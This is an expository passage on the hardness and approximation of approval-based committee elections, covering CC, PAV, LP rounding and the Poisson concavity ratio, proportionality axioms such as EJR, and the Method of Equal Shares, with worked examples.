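Feige's bound applies to polynomial-time algorithms. Exhaustive search reaches 100 percent in about mᵏ steps, and the bound leaves open whether a much faster algorithm could beat 63.2 percent. Until October 2026, researchers had what looked like good evidence that none could.

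The evidence came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), here the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes a number of steps exponential in the number of variables, and from stronger versions of it. One of these, Gap-ETH, is the assumption that exponential time is needed even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails some fixed fraction of the clauses. Under Gap-ETH, *Tight FPT Approximations for k-Median and k-Means* (2019) showed that no algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in k achieves an approximation ratio better than 1 − 1/e. Under the same assumption, Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, proved that the exponent on the input size must grow in proportion to k, as it does in exhaustive search. This rules out an exponent of √k, for example, even if some committee is known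 to serve everyone. Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More*, assumed only ETH but proved a weaker bound, that the exponent grows at least as fast as some small power of k.

Exact algorithms seemed to face even tighter limits. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that no algorithm for satisfiability is substantially faster than trying all assignments when clauses may be of any length. *Near-Tight Algorithms* showed that, under SETH, no algorithm can solve CC exactly on m items in time proportional to cᵐ for any constant c below 2, even ignoring polynomial factors. Trying every set of items takes about 2ᵐ steps, so exhaustive search would have been essentially optimal.

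In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved ETH, as Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. Gap-ETH and SETH each imply ETH, so they are false too. All the limits in the last two paragraphs therefore rest on false assumptions, as does the exponential lower bound for Thiele rules in general, which assumed ETH.

This does not mean that a faster committee algorithm exists, because the proofs only show how to turn a fast committee algorithm into a fast 3-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. Even for 3-SAT, the improvement is purely theoretical so far, because Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to Voss. Feige's bound is unaffected, since it assumes only that P and NP differ, and refuting ETH does not establish that they are equal (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental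 rule of computer science?*).

A weaker hypothesis recovers part of the lost result. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) uses *weak ETH*, which allows a formula of size s to be solved in less than exponential time, but rules out any algorithm that needs only about 2 to the power sᶜ steps for a fixed c below 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) notes that the gap version of 3-SAT is then almost as hard. Feige's construction enlarges a formula only polynomially, so beating 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin would still take time exponential in some power of the election's size. But the committees in that construction grow with the formula, so the result gives no lower bound on the running time for committees of five or ten.

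For small committees, the limits now depend on other conjectures. Betzler and colleagues had shown that exact CC is not fixed-parameter tractable in k unless the complexity classes FPT and W[2] coincide. They coincide only if a fixed-parameter algorithm can find k people in a social network who between them know everyone else. The failure of ETH is not known to make such an algorithm more likely.

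For approximate committees, the relevant conjecture is the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles with k variables, each with many possible values, and constraints between them. The hypothesis is that even when some assignment meets every constraint, no algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in k can always find one that meets nearly all of them. *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP* (2024) shows that the hypothesis is true exactly if no such algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best score for maximum coverage. Guruswami and others had proved the hypothesis from ETH, but that proof no longer settles it. Whether extra time helps with small committees and unrestricted ballots is therefore less settled than it seemed a year earlier.

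### Short ballots

Extra computing time helps if every agent approves only a few items. *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time* (2013) proposed studying CC with a limit of p approvals per agent because Feige's bound leaves little room to improve the approximation without one. With such a limit, an organizer can keep only the most approved items and search exhaustively among them. According to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, keeping 2pk/(1 − β) + k items, rounded up, is enough to reach a share β of the best score.

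For three seats, two approvals per agent and a target of 90 percent, the method keeps 123 items. These form 302,621 possible committees, which a computer can score quickly, even if the election began with 50,000 items. The method works because a group of agents with short ballots can't supply most of the support for many popular items. If the best committee contains an unpopular item, some popular item outside it must get most of its support from agents who approve none of the committee's other items. Replacing the unpopular item with that one reduces the number of agents with an approved item only slightly, if at all.

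Short ballots can also speed up the search for an exact optimum. Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic (2026), in *Conditionally Tight Algorithms for Maximum k-Coverage and Partial k-Dominating Set*, work out when an algorithm can improve on the exponent of exhaustive search. Let m be the number of items and f the largest number that any agent approves. Their algorithm achieves a better exponent if the number of agents is well below (m/f)³, or if every item has well below (m/f)² approvals. With 1,000 items and at most ten approvals per agent, these thresholds are a million agents and 10,000 approvals per item. The thresholds are only a rough guide for real elections, because they ignore factors that depend on k alone and can be very large.

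Fischer and colleagues show that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for elections that exceed both thresholds, assuming a hypothesis about *hypercliques*, which are groups of k points in which every three are linked. The hypothesis is that no algorithm finds hypercliques much faster than trying every group of k points. It is separate from ETH, and the 2026 refutation does not by itself disprove it.

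## Proportional Approval Voting: how close an algorithm can get

Algorithms can get closer to the best score under PAV than under CC. For CC, the greedy algorithm's 63.2 percent is the most any fast method can guarantee unless P equals NP. For PAV, the limit under the same assumption is 79.65 percent, which a slower method achieves. PAV is easier to approximate because a second approved item still adds half a point, so a committee that serves the same agents twice wastes less.

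### Thiele's two shortcuts

Sequential PAV, which Sweden adapted, is the greedy algorithm for PAV and fills seats one at a time. In each round, an agent with t approved items already on the committee gives 1/(t + 1) points to each of its other approved items, and the item with the most points gets the seat. A ballot's weight therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 as its approved items win seats.

*Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* (Papasotiropoulos, 2026) gives a small election in which the greedy algorithm misses the highest-scoring pair. Ten agents choose two items from three. Three agents approve a and b, three approve a and c, two approve only b, and two approve only c. Item a has six approvals and the others have five each, so the greedy algorithm starts with a. Adding b or c then contributes 3 × 1/2 + 2 = 3.5 points, for a total of 9.5. Choosing b and c would give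 every agent one approved item, for a score of 10.

The loss can be larger. Dudycz, Manurangsi and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Approximation for Proportional Approval Voting*, prove an upper limit on the greedy algorithm's ratio that depends only on the second weight, p:

(1 − e^(−(1 − p))) / (1 − p)

For PAV, p is 1/2 and the limit is about 78.7 percent, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee lies between 63.2 and 78.7 percent. Dudycz and colleagues left its exact value open.

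Thiele also proposed a backward version, which Thiele preferred, according to Papasotiropoulos. It starts with all the items and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the PAV score least. In the example, removing a lowers the score by 3 points, and removing b or c lowers it by 3.5, so the method drops a and finds the best committee. LiquidFeedback, a platform for online deliberation, uses this method to sort its participants' proposals.

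In the worst case, however, the backward method has no guarantee. Suppose there is one seat, and 110 agents approve a. They form ten groups of 11, and each group also approves ten items of its own. Each of those 100 items has ten further supporters who approve nothing else. At the start, removing a lowers the total score by 10, since each of its 110 supporters loses 1/11 of a point, while removing any other item lowers it by 11. The method therefore removes a first and ends up with an item that has 21 approvals instead of 110. In larger versions of this election, the ratio of the method's score to the best possible score approaches zero.

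The method does much better when it has few items to remove. If an agent approves t of the remaining items, removing any one of them lowers that agent's score by 1/t, so these possible losses total one point per agent. Summed over all agents, they are no more than the current score. When s items are left, at least one of them can therefore be removed with a loss of at most 1/s of the score. The first removal leaves the best possible set of m − 1 items, which scores at least as much as the best committee of k. Each later removal keeps at least (s − 1)/s of the score, and multiplying these fractions guarantees at least k/(m − 1) of the best committee's score. For ten seats and twelve items, that is 91 percent.

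On ordinary ballots the choice between the two shortcuts seems to matter little. An experimental comparison by Lackner and Skowron found them "virtually indistinguishable".

### Fractional committees

To beat the greedy algorithm's guarantee, researchers start by writing the exact problem as an *integer program*, which is a list of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. For each item c, the variable x_c is 1 if c is on the committee and 0 if not. For each agent i and each number ℓ, the variable y_{i,ℓ} is 1 if agent i has at least ℓ approved items on the committee. For PAV, the program is:

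- maximize the sum over all agents i of y_{i,1} + y_{i,2}/2 + y_{i,3}/3 + …
- the x_c add up to k
- for each agent i, y_{i,1} + y_{i,2} + y_{i,3} + … is at most the sum of x_c over the items that i approves
- every x and y is 0 or 1

The program needs no constraint that y_{i,1} must become 1 before y_{i,2}, because y_{i,1} is worth more and the best solution fills it first. The same program works for every Thiele rule, with that rule's weights in place of 1, 1/2, 1/3. If the weights could rise, the program would fail, because the solution could then include the points for a second item without those for a first.

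Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, since its solution is the PAV committee. The *linear relaxation* drops the last condition and lets every variable take any value from 0 to 1. This makes it a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Its solution is a fractional committee, which might contain half of one item and a third of another.

Let φ(j) be the value of j approved items to an agent. Under PAV, φ(1) = 1, φ(2) = 1.5 and φ(3) ≈ 1.83. If the shares of an agent's approved items add up to 1.5, their value in the relaxation is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, because the first item counts in full and the second counts half. In general, a total share of x has value φ(x), where φ is linear between consecutive whole numbers.

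Suppose six agents each approve a different pair from the items a, b, c and d, and there are two seats. Any two items give one agent 1.5 points, four agents 1 point each and the last agent nothing, for a total of 5.5. The relaxation can instead take half of every item. For each agent, the halves of its two approved items add up to 1 and give it 1 point, for a total of 6.

Every real committee is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's best value is at least the best real score. An organizer can use this value, like the bound from the k largest gains, to prove a stronger guarantee for a particular greedy committee.

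### Rounding without losing score

A lottery can turn shares into a committee by including each item independently, with its share as the probability. In the example, an agent gets both of its approved items with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/4. On average, each agent gets 0.875 points and the six agents together get 5.25. But the lottery may draw one item or four instead of two.

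*Pipage rounding*, a technique Ageev and Sviridenko published in 2004, always ends with exactly k items and scores at least as much as the lottery does on average. It takes two items with fractional shares, then raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. It raises whichever share gives the higher expected score, then repeats with another pair.

One of the two directions never lowers the expected score. Suppose the shares of a and b change. For agents who approve only one of these items, the expected score changes linearly. For agents who approve both, it also depends on the chance of drawing both, which is the product of the two shares. A larger product lowers the expected score, because the second item drawn counts for less than the first. As the shares move, the product follows a curve that bends downward, so the expected score follows one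 that bends upward, which is highest at one of its ends.

In the example, two steps are enough:

| Shares of a, b, c, d | Expected PAV score |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 5.25 |
| 1, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 5.375 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5.5 |

Each step settles at least one item, so there are never more steps than items. The method doesn't need to run the lottery, because it can calculate the expected scores from each agent's chances of getting one approved item, two, and so on.

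### The Poisson concavity ratio

The remaining loss is the difference between the relaxation's value and the lottery's expected score. Both are sums over agents, so it is enough to bound the loss for a single agent.

If the shares of an agent's approved items add up to 1, the relaxation gives the agent one point. When a single item has the whole share, the lottery gives the agent that item for certain. When the share is spread over several items, the agent sometimes gets two or three of them and sometimes none.

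| Approved items, with equal shares | Expected PAV score of the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.810 |

As the number of items grows, the distribution of the number the agent gets approaches a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events happen out of many unlikely ones. With mean x, the probability of exactly j events is e^(−x) xʲ/j!. Barman and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. A Poisson number is more spread out than the result of any such lottery with the same mean, and spread lowers the expected value when each extra item is worth less than the one before.

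An agent with a total share of x therefore expects at least E[φ(Poi(x))], where Poi(x) is a Poisson number with mean x and E is the average. The relaxation gives φ(x). The guarantee is the smallest ratio between the two, which Barman and colleagues call the *Poisson concavity ratio*:

the smallest value of E[φ(Poi(x))] / φ(x), for x = 1, 2, 3, …

Checking whole numbers is enough, because the ratio at a fractional x is at least the smaller of the ratios at the two nearest whole numbers, counting the ratio at 0 as 1.

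For PAV at x = 1, φ(x) is 1 and the ratio is simply the average of φ(j), with each j weighted by its Poisson probability:

| j | Probability of exactly j | φ(j) | Running total of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36788 | 1 | 0.36788 |
| 2 | 0.18394 | 1.5 | 0.64379 |
| 3 | 0.06131 | 1.83333 | 0.75620 |
| 4 | 0.01533 | 2.08333 | 0.78813 |
| 5 | 0.00307 | 2.28333 | 0.79513 |
| 6 | 0.00051 | 2.45 | 0.79638 |

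The series converges to 0.79659…, usually quoted as 0.7965. The same calculation gives about 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.92 at x = 3, so x = 1 is the worst case. Solving the relaxation and rounding the result therefore gives a committee with at least 79.65 percent of the best PAV score.

Dudycz and colleagues proved this for PAV and for all other *geometrically dominant* weights, meaning that the ratio of each weight to the one before it never decreases. For PAV, these ratios start at 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The worst case for such weights is x = 1. Barman and colleagues extended the guarantee to all weights that never increase, for which the worst x may be larger.

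### Other weights

Suppose passengers watch their best ℓ films and ignore the rest, so that the first ℓ weights are 1 and all later ones are 0. The worst case is then x = ℓ, and the ratio is

1 − ℓ^ℓ e^(−ℓ)/ℓ!

The subtracted term is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean ℓ equals ℓ. The formula gives 0.632 for ℓ = 1, which is CC's 1 − 1/e, and rises to 0.729 for ℓ = 2, 0.776 for ℓ = 3, 0.875 for ℓ = 10 and 0.960 for ℓ = 100. The relaxation gives an agent with a total share of ℓ the full ℓ points, but the lottery sometimes selects more than ℓ films the agent approves, wasting the extras, and sometimes fewer. The resulting loss is a smaller fraction of the ℓ points when ℓ is larger. The rising ratio is consistent with the PTAS for the weights 1, …, 1, 0, where ℓ is one less than the number of seats.

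The two papers give these ratios for other weights:

| Weights | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.708 |
| 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, … | 0.739 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0, … | 0.791 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … (PAV) | 0.797 |

The weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 belong to the Sainte-Laguë method, another way of dividing seats among parties. The third row is PAV with a limit of three counted items per agent. It isn't geometrically dominant, because its weights fall gently and then drop to zero, so its ratio comes from the general theorem. The limit lowers the ratio only slightly, since a Poisson number with mean 1 is rarely above three.

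### Why no fast algorithm does better

Dudycz and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a higher ratio for PAV unless P equals NP. They use the elections from Feige's proof for CC unchanged and recalculate the scores.

In Feige's 3 × 3 × 3 cube, choosing three parallel layers gives each of the 27 agents exactly one approved item, for a PAV score of 27. Choosing one layer in each direction gives 12 agents one approved item, 6 agents two, 1 agent three and 8 agents none. The PAV score is then 12 + 6 × 1.5 + 1.83 = 22.83, or 84.6 percent of 27. Under CC, the same choice achieves 70.4 percent of the maximum score.

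In a cube with t layers in each direction, a random agent belongs to any given layer with probability 1/t, independently for layers in different directions. If a committee consists of t layers in different directions, the number of items an agent approves is the number of successes in t independent draws with probability 1/t each. As t grows, this number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the average score falls towards 0.7965. The same lottery limits the algorithm, so the bad committees in these hard elections give a bound that meets the algorithm's.

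Finding parallel layers in all the cubes at once is as hard as solving the underlying formula, as it was for CC. Dudycz and colleagues start from *Label Cover*, the puzzle behind Feige's questioning of provers. Each point in the puzzle needs one label from a list, and each constraint joins t points and translates their labels into directions. It is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of puzzle. In the first, some labelling makes all t directions agree in every constraint. In the second, no labelling makes even two directions agree in more than a small fraction of the constraints. Each constraint becomes a cube, and each item is a point together with one of its labels. The committee has one seat per point.

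A committee could instead include several labels of one point and none of another, giving some cubes far more layers than others. The proof has to show that this doesn't help. The average score in a cube rises more and more slowly as layers are added, so an even spread is at least as good as an uneven one. Because the weights fall towards zero, another layer adds almost nothing to a cube that already has a huge number of them.

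If the worst x is larger than 1, ordinary cubes don't work as the gadget. With weights 1, 1, 0, for example, a committee that gives every agent one item earns only half of the possible points. Barman and colleagues therefore replace the directions with collections of overlapping sets. Each collection covers every agent exactly x times, but sets from different collections overlap as if chosen at random. If the puzzle has a solution, some committee gives each agent x approved items and a score of φ(x). If it doesn't, and under any labelling hardly any constraint has two directions that agree, the average score is at most about E[φ(Poi(x))]. The gadget's size doesn't depend on the size of the puzzle, so a computer can find one by exhaustive search without affecting the overall running time.

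For the rule that counts ℓ items, Barman, Fawzi, Ghoshal and Gürpınar had already found the ratio, but their proof that it is optimal assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim about a puzzle similar to Label Cover. The newer proof assumes only that P and NP differ. Both papers also showed that much more running time wouldn't help, but only under Gap-ETH, the assumption behind the similar limits for CC.

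The hardness theorem applies only to weights that fall to zero. If the first weight is 1 and every later weight is 1 − c, the algorithm guarantees a share of 1 − c/e, which is 81.6 percent for c = 1/2. Barman and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm can beat this guarantee.

### A faster algorithm

The relaxation is slow to solve in large elections because it has a variable or a constraint for nearly every approval. The Google Research paper *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (Fahrbach, Liaee and Zadimoghaddam, 2026) keeps the relaxation but avoids the linear programming. Its main application is choosing training data for machine learning, where the items are documents and the agents are topics that the chosen documents should cover.

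Simpler methods have difficulty because φ has a corner at each whole number, where its slope changes suddenly. The algorithm smooths these corners slightly. It starts from the greedy committee and repeatedly moves the shares in the direction that raises the smoothed score fastest, correcting them after each move so that they stay between 0 and 1 and add up to k. It then rounds the result by writing the fractional committee as a mixture of actual committees and merging these by random swaps, which is faster than pipage rounding. The guarantee then holds on average over the random choices.

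In the table below, n is the number of agents and m the number of items, as before. A is the total number of approvals, d the length of the longest ballot, and ε how much of the ratio one is willing to give up. The times omit constant factors, and the older algorithm's time also omits some logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Running time | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A × k | 1 − 1/e |
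| Barman and colleagues | (m + n)^2.37 × log(1/ε) + m × A × d | Poisson concavity ratio − ε |
| Fahrbach and colleagues | (A + m log m) × m × √(log m) / ε | Poisson concavity ratio − ε |

Fahrbach and colleagues also calculate the ratio for new ways of valuing items. If j items are worth log(1 + j), the ratio is about 0.827. When these values are scaled so that the first item is worth 1, the second adds 0.58 and the third 0.42, so the added value declines more slowly than in PAV.

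They also construct elections in which the greedy algorithm does badly under the rule that counts at most c items per agent. The agents form c + 1 groups of c − 1, and each group approves c items of its own. With c(c + 1) seats, the best committee takes all of these good items and gives every agent exactly c. The election also contains decoys, each approved by agents from many different groups. The greedy algorithm picks decoys first because they start with at least c supporters each, while a good item has only c − 1. Once the first decoys have given one agent in each group its full c items, that agent no longer counts as a supporter of the group's good items, so decoys with slightly fewer supporters can win the next rounds.

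With c = 10 there are 99 agents and 110 seats, and the best committee scores 990. The greedy algorithm fills all its seats with decoys and scores 738, or 74.5 percent of the best, while the relaxation method guarantees 87.5 percent. As c grows, the greedy algorithm's share falls towards 1 − 1/e and the relaxation method's guarantee rises towards 100 percent. In the experiments on these elections, the greedy algorithm stayed near 63 percent while the relaxation method approached the best score. The construction doesn't carry over directly to PAV, whose second weight is already lower than its first.

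The results were different on two real networks, which Fahrbach and colleagues turned into elections by having each member approve itself and its neighbours. On a Facebook network with 4,039 members, two counted items per agent and 20 seats, the greedy committee scored 5,607 and the best committee from the older method scored 5,653, less than one percent more. With 100 seats, greedy scored 7,377 and beat every other method. On a network of 317,080 researchers, no method beat greedy with up to 100 seats. The new algorithm found better committees there when the number of seats was much larger and only one item counted per agent.

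The new algorithm improved speed much more clearly than it improved the score. For the researchers' network, again with two counted items, it took about one to two seconds. The fastest of three linear programming solvers, followed by pipage rounding, took 50 to 87 seconds, and one of the other two solvers found no solution within its ten-minute limit.

The new algorithm's results depended on its step size, though. In the Facebook election with 20 seats, the largest step size gave a committee that scored only 4,643, well below the greedy committee it had started from. Anyone who uses the method should keep the greedy committee and return it if the new one scores lower.

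## What approximate committees lose in proportionality

People value PAV more for its proportional committees than for its score, and an algorithm can keep nearly all of the score while losing the proportionality. Suppose 1,000 agents form 100 groups of ten, each group approves two items of its own, and there are 100 seats. The best committee takes one item from each group and scores 1,000. If it instead takes both items from one group and none from another, it still scores 995, but ten agents get nothing, although they are a hundredth of the electorate and could expect one of the 100 seats. With 1,000 such groups and as many seats, the same mistake would lower the score by only a twentieth of a percent, and the loss keeps shrinking as groups are added, so no approximation ratio below 1 can guarantee every such group a seat.

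### What a group can claim

Aziz, Brill and colleagues made this expectation precise in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). With n agents and k seats, a group of n/k agents is large enough to claim one seat. A committee provides *justified representation* if every group of at least n/k agents who all approve a common item includes at least one agent who approves an item on the committee. The committee that scores 995 fails this test.

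*Extended justified representation* (EJR) covers larger groups. If at least ℓ × n/k agents all approve the same ℓ items, at least one of those agents must approve ℓ or more items on the committee.

Without the agent who approves only g, the ten-agent example has nine agents and three seats. Three agents are then enough for one seat, so the six who approve a, b and c have a claim to two items, and the three who approve d, e and f to one.

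| Committee | Approved items for each of the six | For each of the three | PAV score | Justified representation | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 11 | no | no |
| a, d, e | 1 | 2 | 10.5 | yes | no |
| a, b, d | 2 | 1 | 12 | yes | yes |

The first committee scores higher than the second, but only the second provides justified representation.

Both conditions require only one satisfied member in a group, and the rest may get less. Aziz and colleagues considered requiring an approved item for every member, but for some ballots no committee can do this. The conditions also have a sharp threshold for group size. With the tenth agent back, a group needs more than three agents to claim one seat, so the group of three loses its claim, even though PAV still gives it a seat.

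Aziz and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm for CC always provides plain justified representation, so it is easy to achieve. Suppose n/k agents who approve a common item remained unserved at the end. The algorithm could have picked that item in any round, so it must have served at least n/k new agents in each of the k rounds. That adds up to all n agents, which contradicts the assumption.

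CC does not provide EJR, however. If 98 agents approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d, CC fills three seats with c, d and either a or b. Every agent then has an approved item, but EJR entitles the 98 to two.

### Why the best PAV committee provides EJR

Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV always provides EJR by showing that a swap could raise the PAV score of any committee that fails EJR. The version of the proof below also shows by how much the swap raises the score.

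Suppose a committee violates EJR. Then at least ℓ × n/k agents approve the same ℓ items, but each of them has fewer than ℓ approved items on the committee, so at least one of the shared items, c, is missing from it.

1. Add c as an extra item. Each member of the group gains at least 1/ℓ of a point, so the score rises by at least n/k.
2. For each of the k + 1 items, work out how far the score would fall without it. As with the backward method, these losses total at most one point per agent, so they sum to at most n.
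3. The loss for c is at least n/k, so the losses for the other k items sum to at most n − n/k. The smallest of them is at most n/k − n/k².
4. Remove the item with the smallest loss. The committee has k items again, and its score is at least n/k² higher than at the start.

No swap can raise the best committee's score, so that committee provides EJR. In the nine-agent example, adding d to the committee a, b, c gains 3 points and then removing c loses 2. The net gain of 1 point is exactly the guaranteed gain, n/k².

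The argument uses only one missing item that the whole group approves, so PAV also satisfies a stronger condition called EJR+. Under EJR+, some member of the group must have at least ℓ approved items on the committee if the whole group approves even one item outside it, whereas EJR requires the group to have ℓ items in common. EJR+ is easy to check by counting, for each item left out and each ℓ, the item's supporters who have fewer than ℓ approved items on the committee. A count of ℓ × n/k or more is a violation. No fast algorithm can check EJR itself unless P equals NP.

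The argument also explains why PAV's weights are 1/j. Aziz and colleagues prove that no other Thiele rule satisfies EJR. If the weight at some position j is above 1/j, large groups can keep a seat that a group of n/k agents should have. If it is below 1/j, small groups can take a seat from a large group with a claim to it.

### How sequential PAV fails

Sequential PAV can fail even plain justified representation. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,199 agents, eleven items and ten seats, so the algorithm leaves out only one item.

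| Ballots | Agents with each ballot |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 5}, {4, 6} | 81 |
| {2}, {3}, {5}, {6} | 80 |
| {7, 8}, {7, 9}, {7, 10} | 49 |
| {8}, {9}, {10} | 96 |
| {11} | 120 |

Items 1 and 4 have 162 approvals each and win the first two seats. The ballots they share with items 2, 3, 5 and 6 then count half, which lowers those four items from 161 points to 120.5 each. Item 7 wins the third seat with 147 points, which lowers items 8, 9 and 10 from 145 points to 120.5 each. Items 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 take the last seven seats, each half a point ahead of item 11. The 120 supporters of item 11 get no item they approve, although 119.9 agents would have been enough for a claim to one.

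This committee scores 1,314.5. The best committee scores 1,361 and leaves out item 7, whose supporters all have another approved item. Sequential PAV therefore fails proportionality here even though it reaches 96.6 percent of the best score.

Sánchez-Fernández and others showed that sequential PAV always provides justified representation with up to five seats but can fail to do so with six or more. Groups with large claims still get much of what exact PAV would give them. According to Papasotiropoulos, members of a group with a claim to ℓ items get at least ℓ − 1 of them on average under PAV, and at least about 0.7ℓ − 1 under sequential PAV with up to 200 seats. For a claim to ten items, the guaranteed averages are nine under PAV and about six under sequential PAV.

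### Swapping until no group has a complaint

Whenever a committee violates EJR, some swap raises its score by at least n/k². An algorithm can therefore start from any committee and make such swaps until none remains. The final committee provides EJR even if its score is not the highest possible. Aziz and others introduced this method in 2018, and Kraiczy and Elkind (2024) describe it in *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting*. The method is fast because the score is bounded. With ten seats, no committee scores more than 2.93 points per agent, and each swap adds at least 0.01 points per agent, so the algorithm makes at most 292 swaps, however many agents there are. In general, the number of swaps grows no faster than k² log k.

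Requiring a minimum gain can stop the search too early. Kraiczy and Elkind give an example with 90 agents and three seats, where 60 agents approve items 1, 2 and 3 and the other 30 approve items 4 and 5. Starting from the first three items, swapping in item 4 gains 30 − 20 = 10 points, exactly the minimum, so the algorithm makes the swap. Now suppose four agents leave the large group and two leave the small one, and each of the six approves only an item that no one else approves. The same swap gains 28 − 18.7 = 9.3 points, so the algorithm stops with all three seats filled by items that the 56 remaining agents in the large group approve. This doesn't violate EJR, because the 28 agents in the small group are too few for EJR to guarantee them representation, but they could reasonably object that the swap would have raised the score.

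Without a minimum gain per swap, no polynomial in k bounds the number of swaps the search can take. Kraiczy and Elkind construct elections, with only polynomially many agents in k, where the algorithm makes at least on the order of k^(log k) swaps if it always takes the first improving swap in a fixed order. This exceeds any polynomial for large k because the exponent grows with k. The construction uses sums and differences of fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 that almost cancel, so that some swaps raise the score by a tiny amount and the algorithm repeatedly undoes earlier progress.

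The result concerns one way of choosing swaps. It is not known whether always taking the best available swap can be equally slow, and a quite different algorithm might find, in polynomial time, a committee that no swap improves. In experiments on real and artificial elections, taking the first improving swap required checking fewer swaps than looking for the best one.

### Removing items from the full set

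Papasotiropoulos proved in September 2026 that Thiele's backward method provides EJR whenever it removes at most two items. Sequential PAV has no such guarantee, since it fails EJR in the example with eleven items even though it leaves out only one.

The guarantee no longer holds with three removals. Papasotiropoulos gives an election with 600 agents, 15 items and 12 seats, in which 100 agents all approve c₁ and c₂. Fifty agents are enough for one seat, so these 100 are entitled to two. Half of them also approve x₁ and the other half x₂. Each of the 100 has three approved items at first, so removing c₂ lowers the score by only 33.3 points, less than removing any other item. The algorithm removes c₂ and then x₁ and x₂ as well, because each of those two has only a few other supporters. The 100 agents have then lost the items that made c₂ seem dispensable, and only c₁ is left for them.

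In general, if the method removes r items, a group r times as large as EJR requires still gets the number of items that EJR guarantees. This guarantee is weak when r is large. In another construction, with 400 agents, 37 items and 20 seats, 20 agents approve a common item but get no item they approve. For every ℓ there is an election in which a group with a claim to ℓ items gets none. The method is therefore a poor choice for cutting a long list to a short one, which is roughly what a platform does when it ranks hundreds of proposals and readers see only the top few. The original case for using it in LiquidFeedback relied on a stronger proportionality claim, which Aziz disproved in 2017.

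### Combining a high score with fair claims

The rounding algorithm that reaches the 0.7965 ratio can also produce committees that fail justified representation. Improving a committee only by swapping members does better on fairness but gives a weaker guarantee on the score. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (Peters, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) shows that a committee that no swap can improve has at least two-thirds of the best PAV score, and that this bound is tight.

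Their own algorithm, also from September 2026, combines the two methods. It first finds a fractional committee that maximizes the sum of the agents' Poisson averages, E[φ(Poi(x))], rather than the usual relaxation. Pipage rounding then turns this into an actual committee without losing any of that value. Next, the algorithm swaps members as long as some swap raises the score by at least 1/(2k²). Since swaps only raise the score, the final committee keeps at least 79.65 percent of the best PAV score, and it also satisfies EJR+. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so adding proportionality does not lower the worst-case score guarantee.

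Peters and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's committee is *weakly Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other committee gives every agent more approved items. They further prove that no lottery over committees gives every agent, on average, more than about 1.345 times as many approved items as the algorithm's committee does. The same factor holds for exact PAV. They credit language models with many of the proofs, including GPT-5's proof that a committee is weakly Pareto optimal if no swap can improve it.

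Full Pareto optimality would also rule out a committee whenever switching to another would help some agents and hurt none. Exact PAV achieves this, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves both Pareto optimality and EJR+.

None of these guarantees keeps the total number of approvals close to its maximum, and no proportional rule can always do so. Suppose there are 100 agents and 100 seats. Ten agents approve the same 100 items, and each of the other 90 approves one item of its own. AV fills every seat with the ten agents' shared items, for 1,000 approvals in total. Because there are as many seats as agents, justified representation requires the committee to include at least one item that each agent approves. The other 90 agents' items therefore take 90 seats, which leaves ten for the shared items and a total of 100 + 90 = 190 approvals. PAV picks such a committee. Lackner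 and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, prove that the share of AV's total that PAV guarantees falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of seats. With 100 seats, the guaranteed share is between 8 and 19 percent.

### Paying for seats

Another response is to use a rule that doesn't maximize a score, such as the Method of Equal Shares, which Peters and Skowron introduced in 2020. It gives each of the n agents k/n units of imaginary money. Each item costs one unit, which its supporters must pay between them. In each round, the method picks the item for which the largest individual payment is smallest. Each supporter pays that amount, or all its remaining money if it has less.

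In the nine-agent example, each agent has a third of a unit. The six agents buy a for a sixth each and then b for another sixth each, which uses up their money. The other three buy d for a third each, so the committee is a, b and d.

The following argument shows that the method satisfies EJR. Suppose a group of ℓ × n/k agents all approve an item that the method hasn't picked. If they split its price equally, each would pay 1/ℓ of its initial budget. As long as they can all afford this, the method picks only items that cost each supporter at most that much. Once one of them can't afford it, that agent has made at least ℓ payments, so it approves at least ℓ of the picked items. This argument, too, needs only one common item, so the method also satisfies EJR+.

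The method's speed comes with two drawbacks. It can run out of affordable items before filling all the seats, and another rule must then fill the rest. It can also pick a committee even though another would be better for some agents and worse for none.

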